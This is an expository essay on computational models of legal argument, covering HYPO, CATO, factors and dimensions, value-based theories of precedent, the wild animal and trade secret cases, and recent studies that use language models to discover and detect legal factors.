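# Values and precedent in AI and law: how case-based models resolve conflicts of values, and what machine judges can learn from them

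## Why judges need values as well as precedents

AI and law is a research field that builds computer programs and formal models of legal reasoning. Much of its work since the 1980s concerns how lawyers use past decisions to argue about a new dispute, and how a judge might choose between their arguments. Past decisions rarely settle a contested dispute on their own, because each side can usually find some that favour it. The judge then has to ask what the law is for and which of its purposes should give way. Researchers in the field call these purposes values.

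In a civil lawsuit, the plaintiff asks the court to remedy an alleged wrong, usually with money, and the defendant resists the claim. In countries whose law descends from English common law, judges make much of the law by deciding such disputes. A precedent is a decided case that later courts must either follow or distinguish, which means pointing to a difference between it and the new case as a reason not to follow it. The duty to follow precedent is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "let the decision stand". Lawyers call a case hard when the existing rules and precedents do not dictate an answer, so that competent people can argue it either way.

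*Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, traces AI work on legal argument to TAXMAN, a program begun in the 1970s. Its author, Thorne McCarty, wanted to reconstruct the opposing opinions in *Eisner v Macomber*, a US Supreme Court tax case. A company had paid its shareholders a dividend in extra shares, and the justices had to decide whether this was taxable income. Justice Pitney, for the majority, compared it with a rise in the share price, which everyone agreed was not taxable, because 3,300 shares out of 75 million are the same fraction of the company as 2,200 out of 50 million. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, compared it with a cash dividend, which everyone agreed was taxable. He linked the two through a series of imaginary dividends paid in preferred stock, then bonds, long-term notes, short-term notes and finally cash. Neither justice made a logical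 error. McCarty eventually got a program to generate both arguments, but it could not show that one was stronger than the other.

The programs of the 1980s had the same gap. Some researchers wrote statutes as logical rules, most famously the British Nationality Act. Others worked from cases, above all Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, whose program HYPO generated arguments in trade secret disputes. Both kinds of program could produce arguments for each side, but they left the user to choose between them. That is tolerable for a lawyer preparing for trial, who wants to know the arguments on both sides and can leave the verdict to the judge, but a program meant to act as the judge has to make the choice itself.

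### Three disputes over wild animals

In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor illustrate their account with three old cases that Donald Berman and Carole Hafner introduced to the field in 1993. In each case, the plaintiff was pursuing wild animals and the defendant interfered.

*Pierson v Post* began in December 1802 on Long Island, where Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds across a piece of waste land called the beach. Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued, and a jury awarded him 75 cents. Pierson then asked a higher court, New York's Supreme Court of Judicature, to review the judgment. *The Natural Law School*, a set of law-school materials from the Ames Foundation, explains that this is why Pierson's name comes first although Post was the plaintiff. According to the Historical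 Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post's lawyer argued that "hot pursuit" of the animal was enough to give a right to it, while Pierson's lawyer argued that the hunter needed physical possession.

Pierson won. Writing for the majority of the Supreme Court of Judicature in *Pierson v Post*, Judge Tompkins held that a wild animal belongs to nobody until someone takes possession of it. A hunter can take possession without touching the animal, by mortally wounding it and continuing the chase or by trapping it so that it cannot escape, but chasing it is not enough. Tompkins relied partly on Roman law and its later commentators and partly on the need for certainty and public order, since letting people sue over a mere chase would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Judge Livingston dissented. He wrote that foxes ruin farmers, so the law should encourage people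 to kill them, and that nobody would keep a pack of hounds and ride all day if a stranger could take the fox at the end. He would have given the fox to a hunter with a reasonable prospect of catching it.

The second dispute, *Keeble v Hickeringill*, is English and about a century older. Keeble had a pond on his own land, with decoy ducks and nets, and made money from the wildfowl he lured there. Hickeringill fired guns to frighten the birds away, and they deserted the pond. A jury awarded Keeble £20. Hickeringill's lawyers objected that he had been standing on his own land and that Keeble had no property in the ducks. Chief Justice Holt let the award stand. His reason, in the 1707 report reprinted in the Ames Foundation's property casebook, was that a man who hinders another's livelihood by a violent or malicious act is liable. Holt still allowed competition, so Keeble would have had no claim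 if Hickeringill had set up a rival decoy next door and drawn the ducks away. Similarly, a schoolmaster cannot sue a new school for attracting his pupils, but he could sue a man who lay in the road with guns and scared them from going to class.

The third is *Young v Hichens* (1844), which the AI literature spells *Young v Hitchens*. The plaintiff was fishing at sea and had drawn his net around a large number of pilchards. The net still had a gap of about seven fathoms (thirteen metres) when the defendant rowed up to it. The defendant won, because the plaintiff would not have possessed the fish until he closed the net. Accounts differ on what the defendant did at the gap. A published summary of the case says he disturbed the fish so that they escaped. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe both men as commercial fishermen and say the defendant spread his own net and took the catch. The difference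 matters under Holt's reasoning, because a man who takes the fish to sell resembles the rival schoolmaster, while a man who only scares them resembles the one with the guns. The models adopt the version with two rival fishermen.

### The law of trade secrets

Most of the programs deal with US trade secrets law, which protects a business against the misappropriation of confidential information such as a manufacturing process. As Bench-Capon outlines it in *HYPO'S Legacy*, the plaintiff must show that the information had value and that the business made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant either used the information knowing it was confidential or obtained it by dubious means such as deception or bribery. Defendants usually answer that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it independently. Words like "reasonable"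 and "dubious" leave a lot to argue about, which is part of why this area of law attracts people who want to model argument.

### Why rules and facts do not add up to a decision

In 1949 Jerome Frank criticized the simplest picture of judging, which he wrote as the equation R × F = D, meaning that rules applied to facts produce a decision. Bench-Capon and Sartor find fault with every part of the equation.

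Facts need interpreting before any rule can apply to them. In one line of cases that Bench-Capon describes, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile. These things don't look alike, but each was dangerous without appearing so. The wild animal cases also need interpretation. In one the hounds have not caught up with the fox, in another nobody has yet taken the ducks, and in the third the fish are still swimming in the sea. Someone has to decide that in all three the plaintiff lacks possession. Researchers in the field usually call such a legally significant pattern a factor.

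The rules are no easier to find, because judges have to work out what rule a precedent supports. Post could cite *Keeble* in his favour, but Tompkins distinguished it as a case about malicious interference with a private franchise. He also relied on a report in which Holt treated the ducks as already in Keeble's possession because they were in his pond. But several conflicting reports of *Keeble* were in circulation. The Ames Foundation's casebook points out that the fullest one, supposedly taken from Holt's own manuscript, was not printed until 1815, ten years after the fox case. In that version Holt says that Keeble did not possess the birds and was suing for the disturbance, not for their loss. On that reading Post had a better argument than his judges knew, since he too alleged that Pierson had acted maliciously. It might still have failed. The legal historian Brian Simpson has argued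 that *Keeble* does not extend to hunting for sport.

Legal rules can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts and on what the rules are. Bench-Capon and colleagues show this with a small rule-based program for trade secrets. The program finds misappropriation if the information was a trade secret, the defendant used it, and there was wrongdoing, which includes breach of confidence. A user cannot tell whether there was a breach of confidence without knowing the case law, so the programmer adds rules based on what the courts have said. Under these rules, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential is a reason to find a breach, while the plaintiff's disclosure of it in negotiations is a reason not to. Both can easily be true of the same dispute, and then the program derives both answers. It now takes account of the case law but still cannot decide the case. Such rules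 are defeasible, meaning that each gives a reason for an outcome, but a stronger reason on the other side can defeat it. The rules do not determine which reason is stronger.

McCarty concluded that a lawyer or judge in a hard case is constructing a theory more than applying one. The theory is an account of the disputed rules that yields the desired result and that the relevant audience will prefer to the opponent's. Bench-Capon and Sartor build their model on that idea, and they explain what such a theory has to contain by looking at how a disagreement about a case develops.

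### Three levels of disagreement

When two people disagree about who should win a case and are asked why, each describes the case in terms that help one side. In *Young*, the plaintiff's lawyer says that the plaintiff was earning a living. The defendant's lawyer replies that the plaintiff did not have possession of the fish, and that the defendant was also earning a living. The lawyers may dispute whether these descriptions are fair, but even if they agree on all of them, they have only a list of reasons for each side and no way to get from the lists to a verdict.

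The parties then turn to precedents, which record how earlier courts weighed such reasons against each other. If a past case had the same factors, they could follow it, but none does here. The plaintiff cites *Keeble*, where a man without possession won because of his livelihood. The defendant replies that Keeble was on his own land and that Hickeringill drove the ducks off out of malice rather than competing for them. The defendant cites *Pierson*, and the plaintiff answers that Post was hunting for sport. These differences are all real, but Bench-Capon and Sartor observe that HYPO and its relatives identify differences between cases without justifying a view on which are significant. CATO, a later program for teaching law students, does somewhat better because it can generate arguments that a difference is important or unimportant, but it too leaves the user to decide whether they are persuasive.

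To go further, the parties have to say why a factor counts as a reason. Bench-Capon and Sartor answer that deciding for a side when the factor is present promotes or defends some value. Requiring possession keeps the law clear and so discourages needless lawsuits, which is close to what Tompkins wrote. Protecting people who are earning a living encourages useful economic activity, which is close to Holt's reasoning. Protecting a plaintiff on his own land secures the enjoyment of property.

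*Young* looks less evenly balanced when restated in these terms. Finding for the plaintiff would serve economic activity. Finding for the defendant would serve it too, since he was also fishing for a living, and would discourage litigation. The defendant's side has every value the plaintiff's side has and one more, so nobody has to rank the values. *Keeble* is harder because the two sides have different values. Finding for the plaintiff would serve economic activity and property, while finding for the defendant would only discourage litigation. The court found for the plaintiff, and from that one can infer a ranking that would explain the decision, with economic activity and property together above discouraging litigation. One can't tell from the decision whether either value would have been enough alone.

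The model adds this backward step to earlier work on precedent, inferring from outcomes the priorities that would explain them. Past decisions show which rules prevailed over which. Those priorities suggest a ranking of values, which can then help with a dispute that no precedent matches.

### Where legal argument ends

Bench-Capon and Sartor think that parties who disagree about the ranking of values itself are arguing about politics and general morality rather than law. Laws apply to a community, and they take its members to share priorities among values, which judges are partly responsible for articulating. A community can change its priorities, and different jurisdictions may have different ones. But a person who rejects the current ranking is calling for such a change, and arguments from precedent cannot justify it.

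The border is clearest where earlier courts have already ranked the values in question. In *Pierson*, they had not. Tompkins called the question "novel", found little help in the English reports, and gave public order as one of his reasons. Livingston put the interests of farmers first, and asked why laws should not change when men do. Both argued in their judicial opinions about which purposes the law should serve, and one of the two views became a precedent. Judges therefore sometimes have to choose between values before there is any ranking to infer from past cases, and they then need another source for the ranking.

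A machine that judges disputes of this kind must turn the raw facts into legally relevant features. It must find the precedents that bear on those features and work out how each side can use them. It must also link the features to the values they serve and settle whose ranking of those values applies. From all this it must build a theory that explains the past decisions and yields an answer in the new case, then choose between that theory and its rivals, several of which may fit the precedents equally well. Where a decision would promote one value slightly and damage another badly, it must consider how much each value is affected as well as how the values rank. It must also recognise whether the precedents settle the case or leave it open.

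## Describing a case by dimensions and factors

Cases that are alike in law can have quite different facts, as the cases of the fox, the ducks and the pilchards do. Researchers in AI and law also compare these cases with *Popov v Hayashi*, in which two men claimed the same baseball. A program that matched cases on their raw facts would miss the legal similarity.

HYPO deals with the problem by comparing cases on dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of a case that can range from most favourable to one side to most favourable to the other. In a trade secret dispute, one dimension is how many outsiders the plaintiff told. The more people the plaintiff told, the better for the defendant, whether the secret is a recipe or a way of making rivets. The facts determine whether a dimension applies to a case and, if it does, where the case lies on it. HYPO has 13 dimensions and 33 cases, and most cases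 use no more than four or five of the dimensions.

### Four kinds of dimension

Bench-Capon shows that the 13 dimensions differ in kind. Some are continuous and run from zero up, such as the number of people to whom the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed the secret and the competitive advantage that the defendant gained, which HYPO measures by the time and money saved in development. The dimension for security measures has eight discrete points, from minimal precautions to having employees sign non-disclosure agreements.

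Other dimensions in HYPO have only two points. For example, vertical knowledge (information about customers and suppliers) favours the defendant, whereas technical knowledge does not. A few dimensions have a single point. If the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change sides, that strongly favours the plaintiff. If the defendant paid nobody, the dimension does not apply, because not bribing people is only what the law expects and does not help the defence.

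Some of these are simple only because HYPO's designers made them so. The share of disclosures that the plaintiff made under a promise of confidentiality could range from 0 to 100 percent, but HYPO uses only those two values. It also ignores the size of a bribe. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) counts 10 of the 13 dimensions as, in effect, yes-or-no questions, so the step from HYPO to its successor was smaller than it sounds.

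### CATO's 26 factors

That successor was the teaching program CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh. CATO replaces dimensions with factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and, when present, always favours the same side. A human analyst reads the case and decides which factors it contains, and the program receives only the resulting list.

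CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side. The numbering runs to F27 because there is no F9. This sample gives four for each side:

| Factor | Favours | Meaning | Counterpart in HYPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 Bribe-employee | Plaintiff | Defendant paid plaintiff's employee to switch employers and bring the information | One-point dimension |
| F6 Security-measures | Plaintiff | Plaintiff took active steps to protect the information | Part of the security scale |
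| F15 Unique-product | Plaintiff | Plaintiff was the only manufacturer of the product | None |
| F21 Knew-info-confidential | Plaintiff | Defendant knew that the information was confidential | None |
| F1 Disclosure-in-negotiations | Defendant | Plaintiff revealed the information to defendant while negotiating | One end of a two-point dimension |
| F16 Info-reverse-engineerable | Defendant | Others could work out the information by examining the product | None |
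| F19 No-security-measures | Defendant | Plaintiff took no precautions | Defendant's end of the security scale |
| F27 Disclosure-in-public-forum | Defendant | Plaintiff revealed the information in public | A point near the defendant's end of the disclosure scale |

Each factor comes with a reason why it should count. In the list that *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) reproduces, the reason for F1 is that the plaintiff gave his property away. The reason for F3, which applies when the employee being sued developed the product alone, is that people should have property rights in what they invent.

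Fourteen of CATO's factors correspond to points or ranges on HYPO's dimensions. The other twelve are new, and most of them concern fair or unfair ways of getting information. CATO's developers had analysed 148 cases, compared with 33 for HYPO, so they found patterns that HYPO lacked.

CATO represents a lawsuit as a short list of factors and an outcome. *Mason v Jack Daniel Distillery* concerned the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason had revealed the recipe in negotiations (F1) and others could have copied the drink (F16), but he had taken precautions (F6), nobody else made it (F15), and the distillery knew that the recipe was confidential (F21). CATO records the case as these five factors and a win for the plaintiff. Two cases in this form are easy to compare, since any difference between them is a factor that one has and the other lacks. CATO's arguments and its hierarchy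 of factors depend on such comparisons.

The absence of a factor is not normally a reason for the other side. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, points out that where absence does matter, CATO needs a separate factor for the other side, and that security measures are the only example. A plaintiff may have neither F6, which favours the plaintiff, nor F19, which favours the defendant, if he did too much to count as careless but too little to earn credit. However, Bench-Capon's earlier comparison of HYPO and CATO assigned F6 to every point on HYPO's security scale except the lowest, which leaves no neutral middle. A plaintiff who only locked the office door would have F6 under that assignment, but no factor in his favour if a neutral middle is allowed.

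### Turning a dimension into a factor

Bench-Capon and Sartor work through the conversion on the wild animal cases. Their dimension is the plaintiff's control over the animal, and its positions are no contact, seen, started (driven from cover), wounded, mortally wounded and captured. The further along this scale the plaintiff got, the better his case.

To make a factor, one picks a position as the cut-off, a side to favour, and a value that deciding for that side would serve. The factor is then present at the cut-off and at every position more favourable to the chosen side. A plaintiff's factor therefore extends from the cut-off up to "captured", and a defendant's factor extends from it down to "no contact". Here are three factors that Bench-Capon and Sartor build in this way:

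| Position | "Sure catch" (for plaintiff, cut-off at mortally wounded) | "Contact" (for plaintiff, cut-off at started) | "No possession" (for defendant, cut-off at mortally wounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | absent | absent | present |
| Seen | absent | absent | present |
| Started | absent | present | present |
| Wounded | absent | present | present |
| Mortally wounded | present | present | present |
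| Captured | present | present | absent |

The factors "sure catch" and "no possession" have the same cut-off but favour opposite sides. If a hunter has mortally wounded an animal, he can argue that he was sure to catch it, and his opponent can argue that the hunter had not yet caught it. The model allows both factors because they serve different values. Finding for the hunter protects property, while finding against him discourages lawsuits over wounded animals that got away. The model does not allow one position to support both sides for the sake of the same value.

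The choice of factors can change how a case looks before anyone has argued about it. Post had only started the fox. An analyst who uses only the factor "no possession" will record one reason to decide against him and none in his favour. If the analyst adds "contact", with its cut-off at "started", Post also has a reason on his side, though the facts are the same. Bench-Capon and Sartor concede that the available factors "can significantly bias our view of a case".

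The proposed cut-off for "no possession" is open to dispute. It implies that a hunter does not possess an animal he has mortally wounded, whereas Tompkins held in *Pierson* that he does if he keeps up the chase. To follow Tompkins, an analyst would have to move the cut-off back to "wounded". Tompkins had to choose among authorities, because the Roman emperor Justinian's law book required actual capture and some later writers accepted less. The court in *Pierson* was arguing about where to put the cut-off, so an analyst who is given "no possession" as a ready-made factor starts with that question already answered.

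### What the conversion loses

Bench-Capon and Sartor fully convert one imaginary case into factors. In it, the plaintiff has mortally wounded the animal on communal land. They use the factor "no possession", as above, and a plaintiff's factor for land, which requires at least a lease. Communal land falls short of a lease, so the converted case contains only "no possession". A hunter who had merely seen the animal on the same land would get an identical description, so a program working from factors could not distinguish the two cases.

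Describing cases only by factors also removes a way of arguing. Suppose a new case matches *Pierson* except that the hunter had wounded the fox. The defendant cites *Pierson* and argues that there was no possession in either case. With dimensions, the plaintiff can reply that he had got further than Post. He defines one factor for the defendant that extends only as far as "started", which still explains why Post lost, and another for himself that begins at "wounded". HYPO supports this kind of reply, but CATO cannot produce it because the two cases have the same factor in CATO, which leaves nothing to distinguish them.

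Legal tests are often matters of degree. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, the summary of American law on which CATO is largely based, courts are to consider "the extent to which" outsiders know the information and "the ease or difficulty" of duplicating it. F16 reduces the second to a yes or a no, but a competitor might copy one product after a quick look and need years of expert work to copy another. Bench-Capon observes that almost anything can be reverse engineered with enough effort, so F16 means little until someone decides how much effort is too much. For this reason, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon returned to dimensions in 2015, using them as a layer between facts and factors so that a factor could be present to a degree.

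Degrees of presence are easy to confuse with degrees of belief. A court may be only fairly confident that the hunter mortally wounded the animal. If the evidence meets the standard of proof, the court treats the mortal wound as a fact and gives it the same weight as if it were certain, rather than the lesser weight of a slight wound. Bench-Capon keeps the two apart because a program that mixed them would in effect apply the standard of proof twice.

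The terminology is also confusing, because "factor" has two meanings. After HYPO, Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Ashley's at Pittsburgh both replaced the word "dimension", which sounded mathematical, with "factor", which sounded legal. At Amherst a factor was still a dimension, while at Pittsburgh it was what CATO used, a pattern that is either present in a case or absent, so readers of the older papers have to check which is meant. Rissland and Ashley eventually wrote a joint note to correct misconceptions about the two notions.

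### Who decides which factors are present

Factor ascription means deciding from the facts of a case which factors it contains. For decades people did this by hand, reading each opinion for sentences showing that the relevant facts had occurred and that the court had decided because of them or in spite of them. Drawing up the list of factors to look for is even slower, since it can mean reading hundreds of cases.

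Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus tried to automate ascription before language models existed. Their program SMILE read short summaries of trade secret cases and assigned CATO's factors, which a second program used to predict who won. The second program predicted about 91 percent of outcomes correctly when people assigned the factors but, by Bench-Capon's account, much closer to 70 percent when SMILE did.

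Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, went further and asked language models to find the factors. They used 174 American court opinions on whether police had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when they detained a motorist. They explained to GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 what a factor is, using CATO's F1 as the example, and gave them 50 opinions in batches of ten. The models proposed rough factors, such as physical signs of stress. A person with no background in this area of law then merged and sharpened the proposals, and in a separate run language models did this instead. Finally, language models marked which factors occurred in each opinion, and the researchers trained two standard statistical models to predict from these marks whether the court had found reasonable suspicion.

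The courts had found it in 71 percent of the cases, so a program that always answered yes would score well on plain accuracy. The researchers therefore used a correlation score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An expert's list of factors, applied by an expert, scored up to 0.66. When Llama applied the expert's list, the best score was 0.61, and with the list that the person had refined, it was 0.56. When language models did everything, it was 0.36. In this test, the better model ascribed factors from a good list almost as well as an expert, but language models were much worse at drawing up a good list. These models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. The test set had at most about 35 opinions, so modest gaps between scores mean little.

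### Looking for factors inside a language model

A model that assigns the right factor may have recognised the legal pattern or only some familiar wording. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for traces of all 26 CATO factors inside three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B).

Real cases rarely isolate one factor at a time, so a language model wrote passages that did, each two to four sentences long. One describes a biotech company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, an example of factor F19. A second model labelled the passages and a third settled disagreements, leaving 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. A human checked 220 of them without seeing the labels, and 217 matched.

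When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a passage contained a given factor. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them test how well a single feature could identify the factor.

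Zhang and Ashley report the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random passage containing the factor higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Using all the activations, the classifiers scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. Using the best single feature, they scored between 0.86 and 1.00, with the lowest score for F14, the use of restricted materials, in the smallest model. Five features chosen at random averaged between 0.53 and 0.58, so the good scores depend on finding the right features. Zhang and Ashley picked each factor's best layer on the same passages they used for the final score, which inflates the results slightly, but the next-best layer typically scored only 0.011 lower.

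However, Zhang and Ashley also trained a much cruder classifier, using only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage and giving common words less weight. It did just as well, with nearly perfect results. A feature that detects F19 may therefore be tracking phrases like "no access controls" rather than the idea that an owner failed to protect a secret, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. All the passages, including those held back for testing, were generated the same way, which probably made them easier to classify by wording.

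A better test would use passages that keep the wording but change the legal meaning. Zhang and Ashley suggest, for instance, describing security measures that somebody other than the plaintiff took. There are already signs that legally distinct facts get blurred. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator both for F16, that someone could reverse engineer the product, and for F25, that the defendant actually did, which lawyers treat as different facts. AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether a classifier would put the line between present and absent in the right place. Zhang and Ashley also did not alter any features to see whether the models' answers changed, so we don't know whether the models use these features when they reason about a case.

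### Does the description already decide the case?

People often say that the decision is obvious once someone has put the facts into legal terms. If so, most of the judging happens during ascription, and a program that starts from a list of factors only combines judgments the analyst has already made.

This point has considerable merit. *Pierson* needs no weighing if it is described by "no possession" alone. The fall from 91 percent to around 70 percent when SMILE took over assigning factors also supports the point. Bench-Capon also describes a later program that decided two trade secret cases wrongly until its developers changed factors that they believed an analyst had misassigned. They may well have been right about both, but this means that a wrong verdict can be corrected by editing the description without changing the reasoning.

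The objection goes too far for cases with factors on both sides. Everyone could agree on the five factors in *Mason* and still not know who should win, because three favour the plaintiff and two the defendant, and counting them is not a legal argument. With 13 factors a side, there are more than 67 million ways to pair one side's combination with the other's, and no court has ranked more than a tiny fraction of them. The drug cases are also evidence against the objection, because the predictions of Gray and colleagues fell well short of perfect even with an expert's list and an expert's annotations. A better statistical model or more cases might have closed some of the gap.

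A more serious worry is that analysts usually take a case's factors from the published opinion, which a judge wrote already knowing the outcome. Judges tend to dwell on the facts that support their conclusion. Gray and colleagues gave their models the sections containing the court's analysis and conclusion, because that is where courts single out the facts that matter. That is sensible for research on past cases, but a machine judge would have no opinion to read. It would have the evidence and the parties' rival descriptions, with one side arguing "sure catch" and the other "no possession". Ascribing factors is likely to be harder from that material, so accuracy measured on finished opinions probably overstates how well a program would do. Zhang and Ashley propose testing their classifiers on case files as well as opinions.

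Bench-Capon and Sartor extend their model to let the parties argue about ascription too. The case is given as positions on dimensions, and each side builds its own factors as part of its theory. This makes the cut-offs explicit, so the other side can attack them. Someone still has to choose the dimensions and place the case on them. Bench-Capon and Sartor note that the parties could also argue about the choice of dimensions, but they don't develop the idea.

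## Arguing from precedents in HYPO and CATO

Once an analyst has described a dispute by its dimensions or factors, a program can search for similar past cases and build arguments from them. HYPO's arguments have three turns, called plies. One side cites a precedent, the other side responds, and the first side rebuts. Bench-Capon sees the same structure in oral argument before the US Supreme Court, except that the justices interrupt counsel.

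### Ranking the precedents

HYPO collects every past case that shares at least one dimension with the new dispute and ranks these cases by how "on point" they are. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares with the dispute every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. HYPO uses this test of set inclusion because counting the shared dimensions would treat them all as equally important.

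Suppose a new dispute involves security measures, disclosures to outsiders and a competitive advantage. A precedent that shares security measures and disclosures is more on point than one that shares only security measures. But HYPO doesn't rank the first above a precedent that shares only competitive advantage, because each shares something with the dispute that the other doesn't. Ranking them would require a view on which dimensions matter more. HYPO therefore arranges the precedents in a branching order called the claim lattice, with the new dispute at the top and the most on-point precedents directly below it.

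Bench-Capon illustrates the lattice with *USM Corp v Marson Fastener Corp*, a 1979 Massachusetts case about the manufacture of blind rivets. The main issue was whether the plaintiff, USM, had taken adequate security measures. Three precedents are directly below the case in the lattice: *Space Aero v Darling*, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with *USM*, while *Automated Systems* shares only two. *Space Aero* still doesn't outrank *Automated Systems*, because *Automated Systems* shares at least one dimension with *USM* that *Space Aero* doesn't.

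### Three plies in USM v Marson

Each side should cite the most on-point case that its side won, unless the other side won one that is more on point. Of the three precedents at the top of the lattice, the plaintiff won only *Space Aero*, so HYPO cites it for USM and argues that the court should decide the same way.

Marson's side responds by distinguishing *Space Aero*, where the plaintiff, unlike USM, had not disclosed its secrets to outsiders. Marson could also point to a difference of degree on a shared dimension. For example, if the defendant in *Space Aero* had gained a larger competitive advantage than Marson did, that plaintiff would have had a stronger case than USM. Differences that make USM's case stronger don't help Marson, because a court that found for a weaker plaintiff should, a fortiori, find for a stronger one.

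Marson's side then cites *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries* as counterexamples. Defendants won both, and neither is less on point than *Space Aero*. USM has three kinds of reply:

- It can distinguish the counterexamples, just as Marson distinguished *Space Aero*.
- It can emphasise its strengths, by showing that it is better placed on some dimension than a plaintiff who won.
- It can argue that its weakness is not fatal, by finding a plaintiff who told at least as many outsiders and still won. Disclosure on that scale then can't be enough to lose a case, and some other dimension probably made the difference.

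HYPO's designers could instead have used a statistical method to find a boundary between the cases that plaintiffs won and those that defendants won. According to Bench-Capon, they did not because they had far too few cases for such a method, which would need hundreds or thousands, and because they wanted to model how lawyers argue, which a fitted boundary does not do.

### Hypothetical cases

HYPO takes its name from Rissland's earlier work on hypotheticals, the imaginary cases that lawyers and judges use to test a proposed rule. Hypotheticals are most useful when a dispute falls between precedents with opposite outcomes. Bench-Capon illustrates a space with two dimensions using the American law on vehicle searches. Police normally need a warrant to search, but they can search a car without one if they have probable cause and the matter is urgent enough. One dimension is urgency, since a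 car on the highway may be gone before a warrant arrives. The other is how much privacy people can reasonably expect.

Suppose courts have allowed the search of a moving car and forbidden the search of a house, and a new dispute concerns the search of a motor home in a car park. A lawyer might ask the judge about the same motor home with its wheels removed, or with its curtains open and nobody living in it. Each hypothetical changes the case's position on one dimension and leaves the other roughly unchanged. The judge's reactions help show where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden searches, and on which side the real motor home belongs.

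Early versions of HYPO could produce hypotheticals by changing an existing case along a dimension, for instance to make it more extreme. Bench-Capon thinks the finished system used this ability less than one might have hoped. The method also needs a person with intuitions about the imaginary cases, because HYPO had none.

### Which differences count as distinctions

Beginners often seize on differences that hurt their own side, so CATO taught students which ones they could use. If the plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won, the defendant can use only half of the possible differences:

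| The factor favours | Found only in the precedent | Found only in the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Usable: the new plaintiff lacks a strength that the earlier one had | Not usable: the new plaintiff has an extra strength |
| Defendant | Not usable: the earlier plaintiff won despite an extra weakness | Usable: the new plaintiff has an extra weakness |

HYPO could already find such differences. CATO added a way to argue about how important they are, which required some knowledge of how factors relate to one another.

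### The factor hierarchy

CATO places more abstract factors, such as whether the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, above its 26 basic ones. Five legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret, each head a hierarchy of factors. A link means that the lower factor is a reason for or against the higher one. For example, if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), that is a reason to find an express confidentiality agreement. If the plaintiff later waived confidentiality (F23), that is a reason against finding one, and it cancels F4.

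Other conflicts are harder to resolve. If the defendant deceived the plaintiff but also reverse engineered the product, did he obtain the information by questionable means? Bench-Capon notes that there may be no general answer, and that we may have to go back to the facts of the particular case.

The hierarchy supports two moves that HYPO lacked. One is to emphasise a distinction by arguing that it supports an abstract factor in one case that nothing supports in the other. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* gives an example in which a defendant cites a precedent where the plaintiff lost after taking no security measures (F19). The new plaintiff took none either, but this time the defendant knew that the information was confidential (F21). F21 supports the abstract factor that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which nothing in the precedent supports. The plaintiff can therefore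 say that the earlier court never considered a defendant who had been put on notice.

To downplay a distinction, a side argues that the difference matters little because another factor in the case has the same effect. Suppose the defendant cites a precedent in which the plaintiff lost after revealing the information in a public forum (F27). The plaintiff in the new case objects that he made no public disclosure. The defendant can reply that the plaintiff revealed the information in negotiations (F1), which also counts against his efforts to maintain secrecy. A side can also downplay a distinction by citing a fact that cancels it. If the plaintiff distinguishes a precedent by citing a nondisclosure agreement, the defendant can answer that the plaintiff waived it.

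The same difference may be open to both emphasising and downplaying, because a factor can bear on several abstract factors. If the factor is absent, another may substitute for it under one abstract factor but not under another. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* therefore calls a distinction significant only if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

### Argument schemes

Adam Wyner and Bench-Capon later rewrote CATO's moves as argument schemes. An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, and it comes with critical questions that an opponent can ask. In simplified form, the scheme for citing a precedent on the plaintiff's behalf is:

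- The new case and the precedent share certain factors for the plaintiff and certain factors for the defendant.
- The court in the precedent found for the plaintiff, so it preferred the plaintiff's factors to the defendant's.
- The court should therefore find for the plaintiff in the new case.

The critical questions, which correspond to the possible replies, are whether the earlier plaintiff had a strength that this one lacks, whether this plaintiff has a weakness that the earlier one did not, and whether a defendant has won a case that is at least as on point. A defendant who draws a distinction disputes the step to the conclusion rather than the facts of either case, arguing that the shared factors alone may not have been enough to win the earlier case. The plaintiff can then attack the distinction by downplaying it.

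In 2015 Henry Prakken, Wyner, Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson expressed the schemes in ASPIC+, a formal system for building arguments and determining which of them survive attack. This lets us check exactly which replies are available at each point. It also shows where the argument needs outside input, because two arguments that attack each other both survive unless there is a reason to prefer one.

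### What the programs leave to the user

Both programs still leave the user to judge which differences matter. This was deliberate in HYPO. *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) describes a "least commitment" approach, in which the program puts off comparing the weights of competing factors for as long as possible. Fixing the weights early could hide a good argument that a court might accept.

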